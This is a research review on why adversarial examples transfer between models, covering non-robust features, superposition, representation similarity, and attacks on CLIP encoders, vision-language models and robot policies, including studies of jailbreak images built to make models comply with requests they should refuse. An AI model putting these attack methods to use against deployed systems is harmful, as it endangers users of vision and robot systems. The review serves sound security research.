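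Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it too generalised to the ordinary test set. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the new network copies features from the old one in both experiments. For example, if a model calls a horse on green grass a frog, its mistake reveals that it associates green with frogs, which is often correct. But they argued that the new network could not succeed on ordinary images unless the copied features predicted the label there. They are right that the features are useful, but attack transfer depends on how many of them a second network would have found by itself, which their reply leaves open.

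In a companion test, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target data made with the ResNet-50 and measured how often attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The attacks transferred more often to architectures that learned more from the altered images, as we would expect if some architectures are better than others at picking up the ResNet-50's brittle features. But there were only five architectures, and those most like a ResNet-50 might score highest on both measures simply because of that similarity. The test links transfer to shared features but does not show whether the data or the architecture caused the sharing.

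### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial inputs contain nothing a second network can learn from. He searched for image changes that would push one ResNet-18 towards a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the correct one. He then tested the altered images on another ResNet-18 that he had not used in the search.

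| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on the surrogate | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at most 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, total length at most 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He repeated the relabelling experiment with these images. With ordinary attacks and the per-value budget, the new network classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly. With his attacks, it classified only 2.5% correctly, far below chance, because it had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible shapes.

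The attack is designed to avoid anything the ten helper networks respond to, so it is unsurprising that it rarely transfers. The failure of Nakkiran's images to teach a new network is more informative. Engstrom and colleagues added the images to the plot from their companion test and found that they fell on the same trend line, with almost no learning and almost no transfer. They also said they had never claimed that all adversarial inputs come from useful features. Both sides can be right, because some of a network's weaknesses come from patterns in the data and others are accidents of its own training. Ordinary attacks find enough of the first kind to transfer.

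Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't distinguish one dataset from another. For any robust feature, someone can construct a second function that gives the same values on all real data but changes abruptly at inputs very close to it. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework is looser than the idea behind it, and rest their case on the experiments. They argue that networks trained under the fixed rule would have failed on ordinary images if the useful signal in the altered images had been only a robust pattern mixed with a useless fragile one.

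He also built a task with no plausible non-robust feature. The images were all black or all white, coded as −1 and 1, with pixel noise of up to 0.1 and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a ResNet-18 had memorised 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its classification of almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Overfitting can therefore create adversarial inputs even when the data has no plausible non-robust feature.

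### Other training objectives and different mistakes

Features that help a network predict labels may not help it do anything else. Li and colleagues compared supervised training with three objectives that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts of an image, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. The researchers built datasets containing mainly either the robust or the non-robust features of supervised networks, trained networks on them with each objective, and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations.

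Each score is an accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same objective reached on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust data scored 0.433 with contrastive learning and 0.307 with the worst of the four objectives. The lowest score for the robust data was 0.791. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the non-robust data scored 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion.

Attacks behaved the same way. They transferred well from a supervised ResNet-50 to a supervised DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3. They transferred poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50, although the design and the photographs were the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective, not "real" features. However, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness by how well it predicts the label, and a pattern can do that without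 helping a network fill in a hidden part of an image. The experiments therefore limit the feature account more than they refute it. To learn the same pattern, two networks need similar training objectives as well as data that contain it.

Networks trained on the same data with the same objective may still react differently to the same altered image. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) counted how often a fooled victim model gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. On three ten-class datasets, it usually did. Liu and colleagues had found much less agreement on ImageNet, but two networks agree more easily when there are ten labels than 1,000.

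Even a victim with the same design and initial weights as the surrogate sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, a small set of photographs, it gave around 20% of the images altered by a single-step targeted attack a wrong label that differed from the surrogate's. Stronger attacks caused the two models to make the same mistake more often, but didn't make different mistakes less common. Waseda and colleagues suggest that an altered image of a cat can contain brittle features of both dogs and frogs, and that each network weighs those features differently.

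They tested this by altering each training image so that two networks would give it different wrong labels. This worked more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They then ran the relabelling experiment twice on the altered images, once with each set of wrong labels. When the images had been altered to fool two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights, new networks trained on the first set of labels classified 50% to 54% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, and those trained on the second set classified about 59% correctly. The altered images must have contained useful patterns for both sets of labels.

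One result fits less well. When the pair was a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% accuracy on the labels aimed at the old VGG-16, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, which is chance. Either that training run failed, or the ResNet could not learn the features that the VGG used. The second explanation would mean that a network's architecture affects which features it can learn from the same data.

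If networks share only some brittle features, an attack computed on several surrogates should rely more on the shared ones. Waseda and colleagues made 5,000 targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 and tried them on a VGG-16. Among the attacks that fooled the ResNet, 9% also made the VGG give the same wrong answer. When they computed the attacks on a DenseNet-121 as well, the share rose to 28%. The number that failed to fool the ResNet rose from 414 to 1,988, as we would expect if the attack could no longer use features specific to that network.

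### Interference between crowded features

A rival account puts the weakness in how networks store features. In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in a network's internal space, and the network represents an image as a sum of such directions. Superposition means that a network stores more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has activation a_i and direction v_i, reading feature j from the representation h gives

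v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j.

The second term is interference. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, with one feature along each axis, and the network adds a 101st feature whose direction has a component of 0.1 along every axis. An image that fully activates three of the first 100 features adds 0.3 to the reading of the 101st, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who raises all 100 features by only 0.05 adds 0.5. Natural images activate few features at a time, so training does little to make the network robust to this combination.

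*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that the vulnerability of small networks more than tripled as superposition formed, and cautiously suggested that superposition might also predict transfer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether changing either superposition or vulnerability affects the other. They trained networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, while adversarial training reduced both. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when features sat in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

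Gorton and Lewis had only indirect measures of superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet-18. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to decompose a network's internal values into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the internal values of robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 on images altered by a multi-step attack. Neither result measures transfer, and Gorton and Lewis note that they could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect.

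Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out when this kind of attack should transfer. They studied a simple network that compresses its input with a matrix W and reads out each class c along a direction w_c. The best small change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ (w_k − w_j).

The best attack changes each input according to how much its internal direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes. If a second network has the same directions, all rotated by a matrix Q, its best attack is (QW)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j), which equals Wᵀ(w_k − w_j) because a rotation preserves angles and lengths. Two networks can therefore use entirely different internal coordinates and still have identical best attacks, as long as the overlaps between their directions match.

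They tested this on an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes found by a standard attack closely matched those predicted by the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

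One experiment varied the correlations in the training data and compared pairs of networks trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours often active together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. All the networks had the same design, and both networks in a pair learned from the same kind of data, but attacks transferred reliably only when the data had enough structure to make different networks store their features in the same way.

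Photographs seem to have such structure. Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlaps between classes in image classifiers trained from different random starting points, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. They also tested whether these overlaps predict how an attack affects classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the last representation into two dimensions, which cut accuracy to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate classifier, though earlier layers may matter. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 even without forcing the representation into fewer dimensions.

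The two accounts are partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by supposing that an attack adds small amounts of many useful features, from which a new network can learn. Nakkiran's attacks would then exploit overlaps found in only one network. The accounts differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues consider a pattern brittle because a small change to the image reverses it, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which features overlap with it. Their transfer rates come from the artificial task, so a good next test would vary the bottleneck in image classifiers and measure transfer between them.

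### Shared data and shared design

Models that learn from "the same data" may train on the same images or on different images of the same kind. If adversarial inputs transfer because models memorise particular examples, transfer should weaken as the training sets overlap less. If they transfer because models learn the same general patterns, transfer should be almost as strong between models trained on separate sets, provided each set is large enough for a model to learn those patterns.

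Most of the evidence suggests that different models learn the same general patterns. In experiments by Szegedy, Papernot, Demontis and their colleagues, attacks transferred between models trained on separate data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates why with two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

Waseda and colleagues cite work by Naseer and colleagues (2019) in which attacks transferred even between models trained on different kinds of images, such as cartoons and paintings. Those models might still have learned some of the same simple patterns, such as edges and textures.

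These experiments show that adversarial inputs can transfer between models trained on no shared images, but they don't measure how much shared images add to transfer. None of them varied the overlap between training sets in steps while keeping the model design, objective and amount of data fixed. Because a network trained on half of a dataset has less data to learn from, a fair comparison would need training sets of equal size that share, for example, 0%, 50% and 100% of their images.

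A model's design limits which patterns it can learn, and its training objective influences which of those it does learn. Waseda and colleagues found more transfer within a family of architectures than between families. Tramèr and colleagues trained linear and quadratic models on the same data, but the models did not share weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that changing the objective reduced transfer much more than changing the architecture did, though all the architectures they tested were capable image networks.

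### Why slightly robust surrogates work better

An ordinary surrogate relies on many brittle features, including some that no other network uses. Adversarial training with a very small budget removes the most fragile ones, so an attacker has to change sturdier features to fool the surrogate. Ordinary victims are more likely to rely on these sturdier features too. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that such slightly robust surrogates made targeted attacks much more transferable, even between convolutional networks and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares.

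Making a surrogate more robust does not always make attacks transfer better. A strongly robust surrogate does not use many of the features that an ordinary victim uses, so an attack computed on it misses some of the victim's most easily exploited weaknesses. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the victim's. Adversarial training helps transfer by increasing smoothness but hurts it by reducing gradient similarity. When the training perturbations are small, the gain outweighs the loss. The researchers suggest that similarity falls because adversarial training changes the distribution of images the surrogate learns from, so its training data no longer quite matches the victim's.

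## Similar representations and shared pretrained encoders

Networks can learn the same patterns but represent them differently. This may affect whether attacks transfer, because a change to an image must alter a model's representation before it can alter the output. Two models can have similar representations because separate training produced them, or because their developers used the same pretrained vision encoder. An attacker who can download the shared encoder has an exact copy of part of the target model, and doesn't have to rely on a similar encoder reacting the same way.

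### Do separately trained models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) conjectures that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, even when they differ in design, training objective and type of data. The reasoning is that images and text come from the same reality, so models that become good enough at either should represent it in much the same way. If this is right, attacks should transfer more easily as models improve, even between models that share no components.

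Researchers often test the hypothesis by counting shared neighbours. They give two models the same inputs and find each input's k nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common. If 6 of the 10 photographs closest to a picture of a mug are the same in both models, that picture scores 0.6. Other measures compare the geometry of all the inputs at once. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

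*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide and deep models can look alike by chance. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this chance score grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. Chance agreement on the k nearest neighbours is only k/(n − 1), or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

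To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that they no longer matched the other's, and recomputed the best score many times. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded this baseline. The trend towards greater similarity in larger models then largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. Inputs still had similar sets of neighbours across models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match.

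Counting neighbours differs from CKA in two ways, because it is local and because it ignores distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two with a global measure that also ignores distances. It links all the inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length and counts how many links two models' trees share. In comparisons between images and text, this agreement survived the correction and generally rose with model capacity. You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how closely the models agreed on its length:

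weight = exp( −|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical distances. As they lowered τ, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened. A low τ is very demanding, however. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1 and less than 0.01% when τ is 0.01. Models seem to agree on which inputs belong together and only roughly on how far apart they are.

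The source of this agreement is less clear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that untrained models were more alike (CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' design. Among trained models, the similarity appeared mainly in the layers that process the input.

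All of this evidence comes from ordinary inputs, but attack transfer depends on how a representation changes when an attacker alters the pixels in ways not found in ordinary photographs. Two models can represent the same photographs as similar to a mug and still respond differently when the same adversarial patch appears beside the mug.

### Attacking encoders the attacker has never seen

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested whether different CLIP encoders share weaknesses. These encoders learn by matching photographs to captions, and many vision-language models use them to process images. The researchers computed one universal pattern that changed each colour value by at most 12/255. They used a pool of up to 64 public encoders to compute it, focusing at each step on the ones it fooled least.

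They then tried the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool, including a SigLIP encoder, a variant of CLIP that OpenVLA also uses. They also tried it on four vision-language models whose encoders were not in the pool. The table gives relative attack success, the share of the clean score that the attack removed. The first row averages this over the nine encoders and eight classification datasets. The other rows show the loss in caption quality on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

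| Victim | 1 surrogate | 16 surrogates | 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine unseen encoders | 48.4% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 34.1% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 9.4% | 21.0% | 29.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3% | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 64.1% |

The pattern had the same strength in every column, so clutter can't explain the rise from left to right, though it could account for part of the first column because these results have no random-noise control. The attack did less harm to LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 than to the encoders alone, but captioning and classification scores are not strictly comparable.

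Huang and colleagues retested several earlier universal patterns on the nine encoders. AdvCLIP, the first attack of this kind on CLIP, dates from 2023. It was designed for attackers with partial access to the victim, and without that access it reached at most 3.1%. Two attacks from 2024, ETU and C-PGC, reached 49.8% and 51.6%. But Meta-UAP, which was designed for ordinary image classifiers, reached 50.8%, so unless clutter accounts for most of these figures, the weakness is not specific to encoders trained like CLIP.

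Attacks still transferred poorly from convolutional encoders to transformers, although they did transfer from transformers to convolutional encoders. The patterns also reflected the surrogates' training data. For example, encoders trained on aerial and satellite images produced patterns that looked like such images. This fits the view that attacks exploit features in the training data.

### When the victim contains the same encoder

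In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker can do with only the victim's exact encoder. They altered each image to make a CLIP encoder's output as different as possible from its output for the original image, without using the language model, the question or the correct answer.

With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average caption score of three vision-language models on COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8, a loss of 94.5%. Accuracy fell by 75.7% on questions about text in images and fell by 45.2% on general questions about images. Mei and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the wording of the prompt when they answer a question than when they write a caption.

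The attack's effect also depended on which part of the encoder's output it targeted. CLIP produces one summary of the whole image and a separate list of numbers for each small square of the image, and vision-language models usually use only the lists for the squares. Attacking the summary lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the lists lowered it to 7.1.

Mei and colleagues then tested victim models with other encoders, including FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial inputs. The table gives caption scores on COCO. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA models and 16/255 for the rest.

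| Victim | Encoder | No attack | Attack on CLIP | Attack on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2's | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | its own | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | a larger CLIP | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

The attack on CLIP almost destroyed captioning in the model that used the same encoder but had no clear effect on the model that used FARE. (The clean scores come from the full dataset and the attacked scores from 500 images, so a two-point difference means little.) A common origin is therefore not enough for an attack to transfer, because fine-tuning can change how an encoder responds to the same pixels. FARE is an extreme example because its developers fine-tuned it specifically to resist adversarial changes to images. Ordinary fine-tuning, such as training an encoder on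 robot demonstrations, may leave more of the weakness intact.

The attack on FARE harmed all five victims, as expected from the earlier finding that slightly robust surrogates produce more transferable attacks. Mei and colleagues tracked the encoders' outputs during the attack and found that changes strong enough to disturb FARE also disturbed CLIP severely, while changes computed on CLIP hardly moved FARE's output.

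### How far the victim's representation must move

Lu and colleagues tried to turn similarity between encoders into a guarantee. Let s(x) be the surrogate's features for an image x, taken after the projector, and let v(x) be the victim's. They assume that a single matrix A converts one into the other, apart from a residual e(x):

v(x) = s(x) A + e(x).

Adding a patch to the image changes these quantities by Δs, Δv and Δe. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the equation for the patched image gives

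Δv = Δs A + Δe.

At worst, the change in the residual points directly against Δs A and cancels part of it. The victim's shift is therefore at least the length of Δs A minus the length of Δe. The matrix stretches or shrinks a vector by a factor that depends on the vector's direction, and the smallest such factor is the smallest singular value, σ_min(A). It follows that

‖Δv‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δs‖ − ‖Δe‖.

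Suppose σ_min is 0.3, the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10, and the residual changes by 1. The victim's features must then shift by at least 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.

The easiest case is a victim that shares both the surrogate's encoder and its projector. The two models' features are then identical, so A leaves every vector unchanged, σ_min is 1 and there is no residual. The victim's features therefore move by the full 10. If the models share only the encoder, the victim's projector could weaken the shift, but Mei and colleagues prove that a linear projector with weights W passes on at least σ_min(W) times the encoder's shift.

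For models that share less, the bound may guarantee nothing. If σ_min is 0.01 instead of 0.3, the lower bound in the example becomes 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, which any length satisfies. Lu and colleagues don't report σ_min, which depends on the worst-matched direction in the two feature spaces. They report that the strongest canonical correlations were close to 1, which means that the models varied almost in step along the best-matched directions. They also describe the shared part as low-dimensional, which leaves many directions in which A could be close to zero.

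High correlations can also arise by chance. Two unrelated sets of 100 features, measured on 150 images, will have at least 51 perfectly correlated pairs of directions because the features outnumber the images. Gröger and colleagues list this kind of analysis among the measures that width, the number of features, inflates. Lu and colleagues report neither the number of images nor a shuffled baseline.

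They also report that a linear fit from the surrogate's features to the victim's had an R² of about 0.654, so it explained about 65% of the variance. Variance is a squared quantity, so the unexplained 34.6% corresponds to a residual about 59% as large as the victim's ordinary variation between images (√0.346 ≈ 0.59). If that variation were 10 in the example, the residual would be about 5.9. If the patch changed the residual by that much, the bound would be 3 − 5.9 = −2.9, and the guarantee would disappear.

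The bound depends on how much the patch changes the residual, which may be much less than the residual itself. A clean image and its patched copy share most of their pixels, so their residuals could be nearly the same. But an optimised patch looks unlike anything in ordinary images, so a fit made on ordinary images may fail on patched ones. Lu and colleagues don't say whether their fit included patched images. Their proof assumes that the change in the residual stays below a fixed limit for every pair of clean and patched images. This is close to assuming the point in dispute, that the victim responds to patched images as the surrogate does.

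A weaker bound is more plausible. Suppose A multiplies lengths by at least 0.9 along the directions that the models share, and the surrogate's shift of 10 has a component of 6 along them. The victim's features then move by at least 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4, even if σ_min is zero. An attacker benefits from this only by pushing the features along shared directions. Lu and colleagues designed part of their objective to do this, and the transferred attack weakened most when they removed the objectives that act on features.

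A large shift in features does not necessarily make a robot fail, because the policy's action depends on the shift's direction as well as its size. The same inequality holds for a random patch that shifts the surrogate's features by the same amount.

### Failed transfer between vision-language models

Image attacks can fail to transfer even between models with the same vision encoder. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested images computed to make models comply with requests they should refuse. It covered more than 40 open models, most of them from the Prismatic family, which includes OpenVLA's ancestor. The images always worked on the models used to compute them but had little or no effect on others, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Computing an image on eight models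 at once didn't improve transfer.

The study found transfer only between nearly identical models. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and initial projector weights, and differed only in how much additional data they were trained on. An adversarial image computed on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was computed on. The effect also faded as a model continued to train. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40% under attack and about 30% without an attack.

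Attacks computed on eight near-copies transferred strongly to a ninth, except when the ninth was the one model whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. No attack transferred to that model. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way visual information enters the language model is critical.

These results are compatible with those of Mei and colleagues, whose attack only had to ruin the encoder's output. A jailbreak image has to produce a particular kind of text, so its effect must carry through the projector and the language model in a controlled way. Targeted attacks on image classifiers were harder to transfer than untargeted ones for the same reason. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that a 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 adjustable colour values. With that many values to adjust, an optimiser can easily find an image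 that works only on the surrogates.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks that directly change its internal values transfer only if the models' representations line up. Like the analysis by Stevinson and colleagues, their proof uses two networks that compute the same outputs from features that differ only by a rotation Q. Attacks on the pixels transfer perfectly between these two networks.

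Suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the features. If w is the original network's output weights, its output changes by w · δ and the rotated network's by w · (Qδ). For a given length, δ changes the original network's output most when it points along w. The fraction of that change that carries over to the rotated network is again a cosine, between w and Qw. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average absolute value of this cosine is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.012, and the rotated network's output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one.

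The argument about pixels is true almost by definition because it assumes that the networks agree on every possible image, whereas real networks agree mostly on ordinary images. The patches of Lu and colleagues and the perturbations of Mei and colleagues also count as input attacks here, since they change pixels to move the representation. In the bound above, if the victim's features were a rotated copy of the surrogate's, they would move just as far as the surrogate's, because all the singular values of a rotation are 1.

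Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization. Universal pixel changes fooled new networks about as often as they fooled the surrogates, or slightly less often. Changes to internal values rarely transferred, although those made in an early layer sometimes did.

They suggest that the image jailbreaks failed because an image acts on a language model like a direct change to its internal values. No two of the vision-language models they compared represented the same images similarly after the projector. When they bypassed the encoder and projector and changed the values that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. Text jailbreaks also transferred to some models in the Prismatic family, with success rates from 0 to 100%. Together with the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues found, this is good evidence that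 differences between projectors can block an attack.

The distinction between input and internal values is less convincing as a general rule for images. Pixels are an input to the whole model, and Huang and colleagues changed pixels in ways that made captions worse even in models they had not used to make the changes. Whether an image attack transfers seems to depend at least as much on whether it must produce a chosen output or only prevent the correct one.

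### Does similarity predict transfer?

Gupta and colleagues also compared 13 versions of one Llama 3 language model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. Attacks on internal values transferred consistently between these versions. The average cosine between their representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA was a poorer guide to transfer, because it exceeded 0.99 for the related versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. They computed CKA on only 100 texts, far fewer than the number of dimensions, and chance inflates it most when there are so few texts.

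A cosine near zero doesn't rule out the transfer of input attacks, because a rotation alone can produce such a cosine. Rotation doesn't affect neighbour agreement, which may be a better guide. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure neighbour agreement between 20 language models from three families. They then tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No pair with high neighbour agreement showed weak transfer, but some pairs with low agreement showed strong transfer.

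Representations can also help predict which jailbreaks will transfer from a pretrained language model to a fine-tuned version of it. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy for a predictor that used the pretrained model's representations and was tested on a fine-tuned version not used to train it.

Angell and colleagues went beyond correlation by making models more similar. They trained a surrogate to imitate a victim model's answers to harmless prompts, without using its answers to harmful ones. The surrogate's representations became more like the victim's, and attacks computed on the surrogate transferred better. This is the strongest evidence here that similar representations can cause transfer, but imitation also makes the models' outputs more similar, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

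## What robot policies share, and what each explanation predicts

Robot policies can share a pretrained model, a set of training demonstrations or a method of generating actions, and the explanations of transfer differ on which of these matters most. To compare the explanations, we need pairs of policies that share one of these features and differ in another. We also need to know how much robot training changes a pretrained model, because two policies built from the same model may end up with little in common.

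### Which policies descend from which models

Most of the VLAs in the attack experiments belong to two families. OpenVLA and UniVLA descend from Prismatic-7B, as does OpenVLA-OFT, through OpenVLA. π0.5 descends from PaliGemma-3B. π0 also has a PaliGemma backbone, according to *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025).

The table covers the versions that researchers test on LIBERO. It includes GR00T N1.5, one of NVIDIA's models for humanoid robots. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied it alongside several VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Open X-Embodiment is a collection of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

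| Policy | Vision encoder | Language backbone | Robot data | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 | Open X-Embodiment, then LIBERO | One token per number, 256 bins |
| OpenVLA-OFT | From OpenVLA | From OpenVLA | Open X-Embodiment, then LIBERO | Continuous values, by regression |
| UniVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 | Videos without action labels, then LIBERO | Learned movement codes, decoded into actions |
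| π0 and π0.5 | SigLIP | Gemma | Broad robot pretraining, then LIBERO | Flow matching |
| GR00T N1.5 | Part of Eagle | Eagle, a vision-language model | Broad robot pretraining, then LIBERO | Diffusion transformer |

Both main families use a version of SigLIP. The Prismatic family also uses DINOv2, so a patch that disturbs only SigLIP leaves DINOv2's half of the visual information intact.

Other policies in the attack experiments are harder to group by ancestry. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CronusVLA as a method that adapts a policy from single images and discrete actions to several images and continuous actions. Like OpenVLA-OFT, it builds on an existing robot policy. Among the world action models, Cosmos Policy is fine-tuned from a video model, FastWAM has a separate action expert that produces 32 actions at a time, and LaWAM predicts changes in the scene in a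 compressed form. If two of these models started from the same video model, an attack could transfer between them for that reason alone, so a comparison has to establish their ancestry first.

Policies can also share data without sharing an ancestor model. LIBERO is the usual source of simulated demonstrations, and BridgeData V2 supplies real ones, with 60,096 trajectories from 24 environments. An attacker can optimise a patch on either dataset, so the victim may have been trained on different images from those used to make the patch.

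### How far robot training moves a representation

Pang and colleagues expected much of the ancestor's representation to survive, because robot datasets are far smaller and narrower than pretraining data. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that how much survives depends on the part of the model.

The largest measured change is in how the model processes language. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on robot demonstrations and compared it with a frozen copy. At the 24th layer, the similarity of the two models' text representations (CKA) fell to 0.34. Within 10,000 training steps, the fine-tuned model also lost 94% of its accuracy on questions about images. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) also reports that robot training damages a model's understanding of images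 and language.

A policy doesn't have to change this much to control a robot. Dalal and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy, which they call anchoring. With this penalty alone, the average text similarity was 0.95. Their full method also trained the model to name the direction in which the robot should move. The resulting policy kept about 65% of the original accuracy on image questions and averaged 96.6% success on LIBERO, compared with 95.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Even a policy with a completely frozen backbone averaged 87.9%.

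Visual representations matter more for an attack that enters through the camera. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained vision-language models with the robot policies made from them, using CKA averaged over layers. In π0.5, the text representations changed most; in OpenVLA, the image and combined image-text representations did. These results cast doubt on the explanation from Pang and colleagues, who attribute their attack's failure on π0.5 partly to heavy changes in the representations it inherited from its pretrained model. They didn't measure those changes, and if changes to visual representations protected a policy, OpenVLA should have been protected too.

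The comparison doesn't rule out their explanation. Shi and colleagues measured image representations inside the language backbone, so the encoder's output may have changed differently. They also had no shuffled baseline for CKA, and Gröger and colleagues showed that chance can inflate CKA similarity scores.

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, examined the encoder separately. They taught π0 the ten tasks of each LIBERO suite in sequence, mixing in examples from earlier tasks, and compared its representation of a task just after learning it with its representation of that task at the end. The vision encoder changed comparatively little, while the action expert changed most. They started with a model that was already a robot policy, so the result doesn't show how far π0's encoder had moved from PaliGemma's.

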